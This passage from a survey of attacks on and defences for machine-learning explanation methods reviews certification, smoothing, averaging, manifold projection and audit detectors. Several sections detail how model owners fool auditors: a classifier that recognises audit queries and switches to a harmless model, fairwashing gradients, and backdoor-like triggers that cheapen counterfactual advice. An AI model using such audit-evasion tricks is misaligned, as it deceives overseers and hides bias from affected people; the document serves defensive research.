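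For pairs of different classes, the requirements are incompatible if t is at least ε, because the same change can't be both below ε and above t. Which one to choose depends on the attacker specified. The untargeted dual attacker is a weak reason to give up the threshold, because it's hard to say who would benefit from a wrong decision with arbitrary reasons. A loan applicant, for example, would prefer reasons that support approval. An accurate explanation will also often change when the decision does, so the change alone is poor evidence of a successful attack.

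The threshold doesn't control which explanation the attacker gets, so it may not stop a targeted dual attack. It also doesn't show that an attack has taken place, because two honest applicants just above and below the approval line would get reasons that differ just as much.

A defender who faces all these attackers can avoid the conflict by guaranteeing that the predicted class doesn't change within δ of x. Attackers who need a different prediction then fail, so the defender only has to add a limit on how much the explanation can change while the class stays the same. Both guarantees are needed, because a classifier whose predictions resist attack can still have explanations that don't. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) trained a small digit classifier to resist attacks on its predictions, and then attacked its explanations. On average,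 58.5% of the pixels ranked in the most important quarter stayed there, only slightly more than the 57.3% for an ordinary classifier.

No useful classifier can give the prediction guarantee for every input, because some inputs are close to a boundary between classes. The rejected applicant with a score of −0.1 is at an L2 distance of about 0.027 from an approved application. The guarantee is therefore impossible for her at δ = 0.05, and the lender would have to decide which attacker matters more. The conflict remains in borderline cases, which are also where an attacker needs to change the form least.

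### Training a smoother model

Defenders can change either the model or the explanation method, and Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate about which works better. The best-known way to change the model uses the curvature argument from the section on input attacks, which limits how much a gradient map can change between two inputs. During training, the developer minimises

prediction loss + λ × ‖H‖

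where H is the Hessian from the same argument. Because H is expensive to compute, developers approximate it or use weight decay, which penalises large weights. For ReLU networks, Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit in 2020 that depends only on the weights and on how many kinks lie between the two inputs. Reducing the weights lowers that limit.

A curvature penalty makes large changes in the explanation less likely but doesn't set a maximum. The developer measures curvature at the training inputs, and it could be much higher a short distance away. A certificate needs a bound that holds for every input in a stated region.

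In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) tried to certify networks on two financial datasets, Adult and German Credit. They could certify only networks trained with their own method, and not those trained with a Hessian penalty and smooth activation functions. The uncertified networks weren't necessarily vulnerable, because the certification method can fail to certify explanations that are safe.

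### Bounds over inputs and weights

Wicker and colleagues start with a range for each input value and, if the attacker can alter the model, a range for each weight. They carry these ranges forward through the network to its prediction, then back through the gradient calculation. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature's score. An attacker who stays within the starting ranges cannot push a score outside these limits.

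Suppose an attacker can change each weight in the loan model by up to 2.5%. The gradient for income must then lie between 1.95 and 2.05, for debt between −3.075 and −2.925, and for tenure between 0.975 and 1.025. The attacker can't change any sign or the ranking of the features. To rule out a particular false explanation, the defender finds the point within these limits that is closest to it. If that point is still too far from the false explanation to count as a success, the attack is impossible.

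For a neural network, the calculated limits are usually wider than the true ones. If x lies between 0 and 1, calculating with ranges puts x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. Wicker and colleagues couldn't certify a standard network for detecting pneumonia, although it resisted the attacks they tried.

Their training method adds the width of the final ranges to the loss, so the network learns to keep them narrow. Computing the limits takes only about as much computation as four ordinary predictions. However, the method pushes the network towards linear behaviour, and in the extreme case it produces a linear classifier. Wicker and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on the financial data, but a loss of 3% on the pneumonia X-rays and 5% on photographs of skin conditions. On handwritten digits, each increase of 0.01 in the input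 range used for training reduced accuracy by about 2%.

On the medical images, they tested ranges of 0.025 for each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 6 levels out of 255, close to the 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed in their attacks. But the images were only 28 × 28 pixels, and the targets were small squares in the corners of the heat map.

For the financial data, Wicker and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it put a sensitive feature such as gender among the five most important features. This criterion covers an attacker who wants to make a fair model look biased, but not a lender who wants to hide a bias. Defending against the lender would require a guarantee that gender can't drop out of the top five.

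The certificate for weights falls outside Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme, which compares two inputs to the same model. It also matches few realistic attackers. A lender who fine-tunes a network to hide a bias can change the weights by any amount. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that there will always be some altered model outside the certified range that corrupts the explanation. An auditor who could check that every weight was within 2.5% of the original would already have the original and could use it instead. The certificate is more useful for innocent changes, such as rounding the weights to save memory.

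### Averaging explanations over noise

Randomized smoothing averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does for gradient maps, without changing the model. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, which limits how much an attacker can change the average explanation.

Levine and colleagues turned this into a guarantee about top-k overlap. Let h̄ be a pixel's average score, between 0 and 1, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If the attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of at most ρ, then Φ⁻¹(h̄) changes by at most ρ/σ. This is the Lipschitz step again, with K = 1/σ.

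In the worst case, one pixel's value falls by ρ/σ while a rival's rises by the same amount. The pixel with average score h̄ₐ therefore stays ahead of the one with h̄_b if

Φ⁻¹(h̄ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(h̄_b) ≥ 2ρ/σ

With σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.03, for example, a pixel that averages 0.90 still ranks above every pixel that averages 0.86 or less.

Levine and colleagues guarantee that at least 80 of the top 100 pixels stay in the top 100 by checking that the 80th pixel is far enough ahead of the 120th. If fewer than 80 stayed, at least 21 new pixels would have to enter, and at least one of them would come from below 120th place. That pixel would have overtaken one of the original top 80, which the gap rules out. To guarantee that at least i of the top k pixels stay, they compare the pixels ranked i and 2k − i.

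The averages come from a limited number of copies, so the gap must also allow for sampling error. With the usual 50 copies of a standard ImageNet photograph and 95% confidence, each average could be off by up to 0.395, so the gap would have to be at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the error to 0.031, but ordinary averaged gradients still gave no useful guarantee. They solved this by marking the most important pixels in each copy with a 1 and the rest with a 0 before averaging. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it ranked near the top.

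The reported ImageNet guarantees are for ρ = 0.03, a very small change. Within that limit, an attacker who uploads an ordinary image file with whole-number colour values could change at most 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each. Changing every value by 8 levels, as in the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, gives an L2 distance of about 400 times ρ.

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* uses uniform noise and derives its guarantee by solving an optimisation problem. The paper describes an earlier smoothing bound for general outputs as too loose to be meaningful for attributions. Its claim that no earlier work had certified attributions by randomized smoothing is too broad, because Levine and colleagues had certified top-k overlap five years before.

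### Certificates for individual pixels

A guaranteed overlap of 80% doesn't identify which pixels will stay. A doctor might need to know whether the highlighted lesion is among them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They mark the top K% of pixels in each noisy copy as important and the rest as unimportant. A pixel receives a certificate if it has the same mark with a probability above a threshold τ. Otherwise the method abstains. The certificate holds for any change with an L2 norm below

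R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

With their usual settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. Raising τ to 0.90 would increase R to 0.19, but fewer pixels would qualify. Each image needs 100 noisy copies, far fewer than Levine and colleagues used. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker editing an ordinary image file could change at most 650 colour values by one level each and stay within R = 0.10.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For explanations of the input pixels, plain gradients and integrated gradients produced hardly any certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, gave the best combination of certified pixels, correct location and faithfulness. Two of the classifiers had labelled all the images with high confidence, so the results may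 be worse for ambiguous images.

A high share of certified pixels can also be misleading. Anani and colleagues could certify much of the map produced by plain gradients at the last layer of ResNet-18, but the map showed nearly the same grid pattern each time. They then arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and asked for an explanation of one class. The certified pixels fell on the correct photograph about as often as chance. Deleting those pixels still sharply reduced the model's confidence, which would normally suggest a faithful explanation. Anani and colleagues attribute the drop to damage from deleting a grid of pixels.

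The certificate applies whether or not the predicted class changes, so it covers dual attacks as well as prediction-preserving ones. This also means that an explanation-preserving attacker can rely on the certified pixels staying in place within R. The certificate applies only to the smoothed map, so it does not protect a hospital that displays the original heat map.

| | Levine and colleagues | Wicker and colleagues | Anani and colleagues |
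|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A minimum top-k overlap | A range for each feature's gradient | A fixed mark for each certified pixel |
| Largest image tested for certificates | About 224 × 224 | 28 × 28 | 224 × 224, or 448 × 448 for the four-photograph test |
| Change covered | L2 distance of 0.03 | 0.025 per pixel value, or 2.5% per weight | L2 distance of 0.10 |
| Computation | 8,192 explanations per image | About four predictions, after special training | 100 explanations per image |
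| Main drawback | The smoothed map replaces the original | Lower accuracy on image data | Many pixels may get no certificate |

Wicker and colleagues cover changes as large as those in published attacks, but only on tiny images, while the smoothing methods work on full-sized photographs only if the changes are much smaller than that.

### A guarantee about the prediction instead

Some certificates with similar names concern a different property. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation stable if adding more features to it does not change the prediction it supports. In one example, the parts of a photograph that LIME selected were enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

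Hard stability means that the prediction stays the same for *every* addition of up to r features. Soft stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Testing 150 random additions estimates this share to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, however many features there are.

They also offer a certificate for hard stability that needs only 22 trials at similar settings, provided the prediction stays the same in all of them. But this certificate allows up to 10% of additions to change the prediction, so it doesn't establish hard stability as they define it. The explanation selects 49 of the 196 patches in each image, which leaves 529,544 ways to add up to three of the others. About 53,000 of these additions could still change the prediction. That rate might be acceptable if failures were random, but an attacker would need to find only one such addition.

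An older method, MuS, guarantees hard stability by averaging the model's predictions over copies of the input with randomly hidden features. If each feature stays visible with probability λ, the guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) added features. At λ = 0.25, that is two patches out of 196. Hiding more features extends the guarantee but makes the model less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that milder smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often improved soft stability with little loss of accuracy, although it is too weak to give a useful guarantee of hard stability.

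None of these certificates limits how much the explanation changes when an attacker alters the photograph. LIME could select completely different patches for the altered version, and both selections could be stable in this sense.

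## Testing defences and comparing results across papers

The only way to test a defence that has no certificate is to attack it, and a failed attack is weak evidence if the attacker was careless or didn't know about the defence. For attacks on predictions, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised researchers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) to state a threat model and then test the defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence. A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a similar result in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for 12 defences meant to protect language models from malicious prompts.

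Defences for explanations have been tested much less. In their 2023 survey, Baniecki and Biecek called the threat of circumventing such defences unexplored. That was slightly too strong, because developers had tried it on two of the defences below. But developers have little reason to keep attacking their own defence after their first few attempts fail.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose a hospital replaces its explainer g with a protected version g*. Before the change, an attacker who wanted to produce the heat map r would minimise ‖g(x̃) − r‖². An adaptive attacker now minimises ‖g*(x̃) − r‖² and chooses a new step size, number of steps and perhaps target to suit g*. Running the old attack on g* tests the defence only against an attacker who hasn't noticed the change.

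The attacker also needs the same limits against g and g*. Reporting results at several limits is better still, because it tests the attack as well as the defence. With no limit, an attacker who wants the heat map of another photograph can submit that photograph, so if the label doesn't matter, the attack should succeed completely. If it still fails, the attack's search method is flawed and the defence may be weaker than it looks. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for attacks on predictions.

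An explanation that never changes resists every attack, so the developer also has to measure how good the protected explanations are on ordinary inputs. The developer should also report what the defence requires, including computing time, any data and any new settings that someone has to choose.

### Averaging several explainers

In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) scale the heat maps from several explanation methods so that each adds up to 1, and then average them. The attacker has to find one change to the image that alters all the maps, which should be difficult because an attack on one explanation method often fails on another.

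They justify averaging with an identity. If E* is the true explanation, E₁ to E_J are the maps and Ē is their mean, then

average of ‖E_j − E*‖² = ‖Ē − E*‖² + average of ‖E_j − Ē‖²

The last term can't be negative, so the error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the separate maps. Suppose two pixels have true scores of (0.5, 0.5). The maps (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) have errors of 0.08 and 0, which average 0.04. Their mean, (0.6, 0.4), has an error of 0.02, which is lower than that average but higher than the second map's error. The identity also holds if an attacker has moved every map to the same false target, so it can't show that the mean is harder to attack.

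Rieger and Hansen tested the 2019 attack by Dombrowski and colleagues on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The attacker knew the network, the explanation methods being averaged and their weights, which makes this an adaptive test. The target was the heat map of another photograph. The first two columns of results give the increase in similarity to the target, so 0 means the attack made no progress.

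| Explainer | Increase in correlation | Increase in top-10% overlap | Mean squared change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Mean of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The mean resisted the attack best, though an increase of 0.54 is still substantial progress for the attacker. The mean's advantage also depends on the measure. By the mean squared difference between maps, the attack made almost as much progress on the mean as on plain gradients (0.89 and 0.92, in units of 10⁻⁹), though Rieger and Hansen remark that this measure doesn't match perceived changes well.

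A bigger problem is that the attacks changed the images by different amounts, as the last column shows. The attack on the mean changed them about half as much as the attack on plain gradients, and about an eighth as much as the attack on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen treat the smaller change as further support for the defence, but it could equally mean that the attacker stopped with most of the budget unused. An attacker who could change the image by 0.0110 in every case might have done much better against the mean. Only results at equal budgets would settle the question.

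They also tried to erase the importance of a central square covering a quarter of the image. The mean kept 14% of the original importance there, while the single methods kept between 1% and 6%. The mean clearly did better than the single methods, but its map still lost 86% of the original importance in the square.

Rieger and Hansen (2019) provide some evidence about explanation quality without an attack in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. They replaced the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's output fell. The mean of the methods scored higher than every single method on four of five networks (on ResNet101, 81.1 against 77.8 for the best single method) and tied with guided backpropagation on the fifth. However, that mean combined five methods, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM but not layer-wise relevance propagation.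 It is a different explainer from the one they attacked in 2020, so its quality score doesn't apply to the later one.

Averaging explanation methods takes little computation if each method does. Rieger and Hansen left integrated gradients out of the average they attacked because it takes about 30 times as much computation as the others. A more basic concern is that their experiments don't match an example in their introduction, a company that hides discriminatory hiring. A company that runs its own model could alter the model, but the attacker in the experiments can change only the image.

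### Removing directions that real data never take

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, consider that more powerful attacker. In their example, a bank's model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds tax paid as a third feature. Everyone pays 40%, so 0.4 × income − tax is always zero, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score:

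0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

Every real applicant gets the same score as before, but the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), so gender now looks negligible.

The trick works because income can't rise in reality while tax stays the same. The set of realistic inputs is called the data manifold. A gradient also measures the model's response in directions that leave the manifold, where training doesn't determine its behaviour. If inputs have D features but the manifold has d dimensions, almost all directions leave it. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any chosen target, there is a model with exactly the same outputs as the original on the manifold and a gradient map that matches the target to within a mean squared error of d/D, with scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

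Their defence projects the explanation onto the manifold, which discards the part that points off it. In the bank example, both gradients become (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender again ranks first.

For images, the manifold has to be estimated from data. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to each image's nearest neighbours. The neighbours in CIFAR10 were too unlike each other for this, so the team used autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. The procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The team describes larger datasets such as ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

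They first attacked unprotected explanations by training networks so that every heat map showed the number 42. The maps reached a structural similarity of about 0.8 with the target. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points on the digit and clothing datasets. On CIFAR10 it fell by up to 0.94 points, more than the "about 0.2 percent" in the paper's summary of the results. A single altered network produced false maps with plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The previous defence, averaging explainers, offers no protection here because it would combine three false maps.

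Anders and colleagues then ran an adaptive test, training new networks to display the 42 in the *projected* maps. Those maps resembled the target much less than the unprotected maps had. The result held when the team more than doubled the weight on the explanation during training.

This is a better test than most, but the choice of target favoured the defence. A clothing image has 784 pixels, but its projected map can only combine 30 patterns of variation among similar garments. The target, a 42, probably isn't among those combinations. Someone who wanted to hide a network's reliance on a logo would only need a map that highlighted the sleeves. A harder test would use a target that the projected explainer can produce, or measure how far the attacker can push the map from the unmanipulated one.

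The theory also has a gap, because two models are certain to have the same projected gradients only if their outputs agree exactly on the whole manifold. The ripple function from the section on input attacks shows why near agreement isn't enough, and an attacker could make such a ripple run along the manifold. Experiments are needed to find out whether training would produce such a model, and testing two weightings of one target isn't enough.

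Anders and colleagues report that projected maps are less noisy. These maps may be more plausible, but it would take a deletion test to find out whether they are also more faithful.

### Sampling SHAP's artificial inputs closer to real data

The remaining two defences deal with the classifier that Slack and colleagues built, which uses a biased model for real applications and a harmless one for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, try to make the artificial inputs harder to recognise. Ordinary SHAP fills in an applicant's missing features from any other applicant. Their version, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives another applicant z the weight

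exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between z and the applicant over the features that need filling in. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Mixing the features of two similar people rarely produces an impossible form.

The attack depends on a detector that separates real inputs from artificial ones, so the detector is the right component to test. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained two types of detector and found that both became significantly worse as σ decreased. They also ran the attack on ten people from the COMPAS data, with σ = 0.5. The harmless feature had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the total than under ordinary SHAP. It is unclear whether the attacker had retrained the detector on local samples for this test. If not, the result applies only to an attacker who had prepared for ordinary SHAP.

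To save computation, Neighbourhood SHAP still sends unrealistic inputs to the model but gives the answers very little weight. A cleverer attacker might exploit this. A lender's service could recognise those inputs as signs of an audit and switch to the harmless model for the whole batch, including the realistic inputs. These tests don't cover a service that remembers earlier queries, because their classifier judges every input separately.

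The defence also changes what the explanation means. In one dataset, more people generally rent bicycles on warmer days, but not when it is already hot. For a hot day, ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive share because it compares that day with all the others. Neighbourhood SHAP compares it with similar days and gives temperature a negative share. Each share is correct for the comparison it is based on. With a small bandwidth, Neighbourhood SHAP also predicts the model's output near the chosen input more accurately than ordinary SHAP.

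This could badly mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score of every man, half the comparison group are men, and gender is coded as 0 or 1 and is unrelated to the other features. Ordinary SHAP gives a woman a share of −0.15 for gender. At σ = 0.5, a man who otherwise matches her gets a weight of exp(−4), or 0.018, while a matching woman gets 1. The share for gender shrinks to about −0.005, so the defence hides the bias even without an attacker. The COMPAS test couldn't reveal this effect, because the biased model used only race, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report each feature's contribution as a fraction of the total. Leaving gender out of the distance would avoid the problem, but the auditor has to know to do it.

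Trying several bandwidths requires no extra queries, so she can at least see how much the answer depends on σ. Small bandwidths give more variable results where there are few similar records.

### Detecting abnormal answers

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) uses a detector that checks whether the model's answer is unusual for the given input. An ordinary anomaly detector would check whether the input itself is unusual, and so would flag many of the copies that LIME makes.

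The auditor starts with a sample of normal applications and the model's decisions on them. For each artificial application, she finds the most similar normal ones and compares the model's decisions on them with its decision on the artificial one. If the model rejected four of the five nearest applicants but approves the artificial one, that decision looks abnormal. She then compares the abnormality scores of artificial and normal inputs, and a difference above a set threshold suggests that the model treats them differently. She can also discard the abnormal inputs and compute the explanation from the rest.

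Baniecki and Biecek reproduce an example that uses data on crime in US communities. After the attack, SHAP ranked a harmless feature above race. With the defence, the explanation again resembled the original, in which race mattered most. They say the defence partially uncovered the attack, but they give no result for an attacker who knew about the detector.

Such an attacker would choose a harmless model that usually agrees with the biased one. If the two models give the same decision on 95% of the artificial inputs, switching between them changes at most 5% of the answers. Some real applicants near the approval line also get different decisions from their neighbours, so a few extra disagreements could easily go unnoticed. The extreme models that Slack and colleagues hid make disagreements frequent and easy to detect. If the lender supplies the auditor's normal applications, it can also choose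 which ones she sees.

### Comparing the threat models

The table covers five attacks from earlier sections and the four defences. Each defence's row describes the attack it was tested against. A dash means the row describes an attack alone.

| Work | Goal | Recipient | Access | Knowledge | Limits | Measure | Human test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019 (attack) | Chosen map, same prediction | General user | Input | Model and explainer | Small change, no fixed maximum | Similarity to target map | No | – |
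| Zhang and colleagues (attack) | New label, original map | General user or doctor | Input | Model and explainer | Fixed maximum change | Label success, overlap of highlights | No | Yes, evaded a smoothing detector |
| Pesce and colleagues (attack) | Any new map, same prediction | Doctor, as an example | Input | Predictions and explanations | Blend of 3% to 15% | Change from original map | No | – |
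| Heo and colleagues (attack) | False maps for all inputs | Regulator | Model | Model, data and explainer | Small loss of accuracy | Share of maps near the target | No | – |
| Slack and colleagues (attack) | Hide a biased feature | Auditor | System | Type of explainer, sample of real data | Biased decisions on real inputs | How often the feature loses first place | No | – |
| Rieger and Hansen (averaging) | Chosen map | General user | Input | Model, explainers and weights | Small change, unequal between explainers | Increase in similarity to target | No | Yes, attack partly succeeded |
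| Anders and colleagues (projection) | Chosen map, same outputs | Bank customer, as an example | Model | Model, data and projection | Outputs close to the original | Similarity to target map | No | Yes, attack much weaker |
| Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (local sampling) | Hide a biased feature | Auditor | System | Type of explainer, real data | As for Slack and colleagues | Detector's accuracy, race's part of the total | No | Detector only, otherwise unclear |
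| Carmichael and Scheirer (detection) | Hide a biased feature | Auditor | System | Type of explainer, real data | As for Slack and colleagues | Abnormality of the model's answers | Unclear | Unclear |

The table lists no tests on people. In the earlier experiments where explanations did deceive people, researchers had written or edited the explanations directly. We therefore cannot translate a 0.54 increase in correlation into the chance that a doctor looks at the wrong part of a scan.

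Most valid comparisons are within a single paper. Anders and colleagues used the same data, networks, target and training settings with and without projection, so the difference in results is due to the defence, at least for that target. Rieger and Hansen kept the photographs, network and goal the same but let the size of the change vary. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compared two versions of SHAP under one attack.

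Comparisons between papers are much riskier, even when the numbers look alike. Zhang and colleagues count a heat map that stays close to the original as a success for the attack, while Dombrowski and colleagues count it as a failure. Pesce and colleagues count any change in the map, so a large percentage from their attack doesn't mean that an attacker could choose what the map shows. Averaging and projection both make explanations "more robust", but averaging was tested against an attacker who alters the image and projection against one who alters the network, so ranking the two defences by similarity scores would be meaningless.

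The COMPAS results also can't be compared directly, though this is less obvious because the two papers use the same data and basic attack. Slack and colleagues report how often race dropped from first place in the feature ranking, while Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report race's average share of the total attribution for ten people. Subtracting one number from the other therefore doesn't measure the benefit of the defence. That would require counting how often race ranks first for the same people under each version of SHAP.

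Local sampling and abnormality detection are the best candidates for a direct comparison, because both face the same attacker. A fair comparison would retrain the attack separately against each defence, test both on the same people, and include models with only a slight bias. It would also include models that have not been manipulated, to measure how often the detector wrongly flags an honest lender and how often local sampling shrinks a real effect.

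### Attacks without a tested defence

Baniecki and Biecek list 21 works on defence and link each to at most two attacks. They link sixteen to at least one of the input attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues, or to the classifier of Slack and colleagues. The links show which attacks a defence might address, but they don't prove that anyone tested the defence against them. The list also omits defences proposed in papers that are mainly about attacks. It leaves out projection, which Anders and colleagues proposed, because Baniecki and Biecek count their paper as an attack paper.

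They identify several attacks with no clear defence: backdoors, data poisoning (including biased sampling of SHAP's background data), attacks on explanations of language models, and attacks on concept-based explanations. One reason may be that all four defences above act when someone computes an explanation, by which time a poisoned or backdoored model is already in use. Noppel and Wressnegger list checks on the training data and on the finished model among the ways a developer could intervene earlier. They also find few defences against explanation attacks and look to those designed for ordinary attacks.

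Defences designed for other attacks may not work against attacks on explanations. A backdoor detector that looks for triggers that change the prediction won't find one that changes only the explanation. Averaging the results of several explainers may not help either, since an attacker who controls training can manipulate them together, as in the case of the single network with three false maps. Making SHAP's artificial inputs more realistic doesn't protect against a trigger in the real application.

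Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed some of these gaps. *ExpProof* could expose biased sampling if its proofs also covered the sample. The pixel certificates of Anani and colleagues apply equally to a backdoored network, but they cover changes far smaller than a visible sticker. For language models, HETA's stability test uses only random noise. None of the three papers tests a defence against poisoned training data or a manipulated concept.

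One of the newer attacks, by Pesce and colleagues, needs only a service's outputs, so an attacker could run it on an averaged explainer by using the averaged map to select the pixels. Pesce and colleagues attacked three explainers one at a time, so it is unknown whether that variation would succeed.

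## Explanations that are not feature scores: counterfactuals, examples, concepts and text

A rejected loan applicant may find advice more useful than a list of SHAP shares. A counterfactual explanation gives advice by naming a change to the application that would have led to approval. For the applicant with a score of −0.1, the letter could suggest lowering debt from 0.50 to 0.46, raising income to 0.56 or staying in the job until tenure reaches 0.51. Any of these changes would have led the model to approve the application, so the lender can pick whichever suggestion suits it without saying anything false.

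Other explanations consist of similar examples, rules, concepts or text. Each form gives the recipient something different to check and can give the attacker something new to alter.

### What the recipient has to find

Vadillo and colleagues set out what an attacker needs to achieve with several forms of explanation. A prototype explanation justifies a prediction by showing typical examples, or parts of examples, that the input resembles. The recipient must be able to see that the input has the key features of the closest prototypes, and ideally those features should fit the predicted class. The most distant prototypes should have features that the input lacks and that don't fit the class. An attacker has more freedom when the prototypes are general, because a prototype that stands for "high debt" fits more rejected applications than a complete past application does.

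A rule explanation states conditions that lead to the decision, such as "reject if debt is above 0.45". To convince the recipient, the rule has to justify the decision, or at least reproduce it, using features that seem trustworthy or neutral. As in the bouncer problem, a single applicant can't check whether the lender applies the rule to other applicants.

For counterfactuals, Vadillo and colleagues list an attacker's aims but no conditions for acceptance. The attacker might force a particular counterfactual, suggest changes to irrelevant features, or produce discriminatory advice that makes the model look unfair. Two conditions seem natural: the applicant must be able to make the change, and the change must lead to approval. She can test the second by making the change and reapplying, so false advice is unusually easy to expose if the model stays the same. But even if she is approved, she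 won't know whether a much smaller change would have been enough.

### Advice that costs more than it should

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) exploit that gap in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. A model's owner wants to favour one group. An auditor measures the distance between each rejected applicant's original application and the suggested one, then compares the average distance for each group. The model passes if the two averages differ by at most a threshold τ.

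The auditor's software looks for an application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the predicted probability of approval and d is the cost. The search starts at the real application x and moves in small steps towards lower values. If the formula has several low points, the search may stop at a nearby one and miss a better one elsewhere.

The owner trains the model together with a small change δ. Counterfactual searches that start at an applicant's data x end far away for both groups, so the advice appears to demand equally large changes from each. Searches that start at x + δ end close to x, so the owner can give the favoured group easier advice by adding δ to its applications. In one illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year. The training also pushes the model to approve x + δ itself, which makes δ resemble the secret trigger of a backdoor.

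The table gives average costs for the Communities and Crime dataset. The protected group is communities with a mainly black population, and the desired prediction is a low risk of violent crime.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group with δ | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's algorithm | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| The same, favouring fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
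| Search guided by prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE, which offers several counterfactuals | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

The 20-fold reduction is unusually large; the reported reductions on German Credit were between 1.8-fold and 2.2-fold. Slack and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on Communities and Crime because the search can use 99 features there instead of seven. A strict auditor might also not accept that the models look fair, because the gap for DiCE is 6.99. For the prototype-guided search on German Credit, the paper reports a gap of 0.06, but the two average costs it lists, 10.51 and 13.98, differ by 3.47.

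The owner has to know which search method the auditor uses. Slack and colleagues argue that this is realistic because regulators often publish their tests, but they leave open whether a model trained against one method would fool another. An auditor can also make the search less predictable. When Wachter's algorithm started its search from a noisy copy of the application, the cost reduction fell to 1.2 times and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%, compared with 81.2% for an unmodified model. Slack and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as a drawback of the defence. However, an unmodified model's accuracy doesn't depend on where an auditor starts her search, so most of the loss would fall on the attacker.

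A search guaranteed to find the smallest change that leads to approval would stop the owner from hiding advice that asks for only small changes. In the first row of the table, changes averaging 1.76 were already available to the other group, and such a search would have found them, or smaller ones, without δ. The auditor would then see a gap unless equally small changes existed for the protected group. However, a guaranteed search may be too slow for a large neural network.

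### Networks that classify by resemblance

Some image networks classify a new image by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are stored parts of training images, and adding up the similarities for each class. Because the explanation is part of the calculation, many people expect it to be harder to manipulate than a heat map computed afterwards.

*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) tested this with a network that had 15 prototypes of handwritten digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, or about 76 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In one case, an altered 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0, but the network still labelled it a 2. The attack meets the formal definition of prediction-preserving, but a reader shown a 0 as the reason for the label "2" would suspect a fault.

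*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) describes an attack that made ProtoPNet, a bird classifier, match its prototypes to arbitrary places in an image, so that a bird's stomach could count as resembling a head. The test used 200 correctly classified images and tried the five closest prototypes for each. An image counted as a success if the attack worked on any of the five, which is easier than controlling the whole explanation. The attack was not designed to produce explanations that a reader would accept. Vadillo and colleagues wrote in the journal version of their survey that they knew of no attack on prototype explanations that took the user's judgement into account.

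*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) assumes that the attacker controls the model. During training, prototype-based networks replace each prototype with the internal representation of the most similar training patch, so that the prototype corresponds to a real image that people can inspect. The attacker supplies photographs of cars for this step. One such network, ProtoViT, then classified bird species with 85% accuracy and explained its answers with parts of cars.

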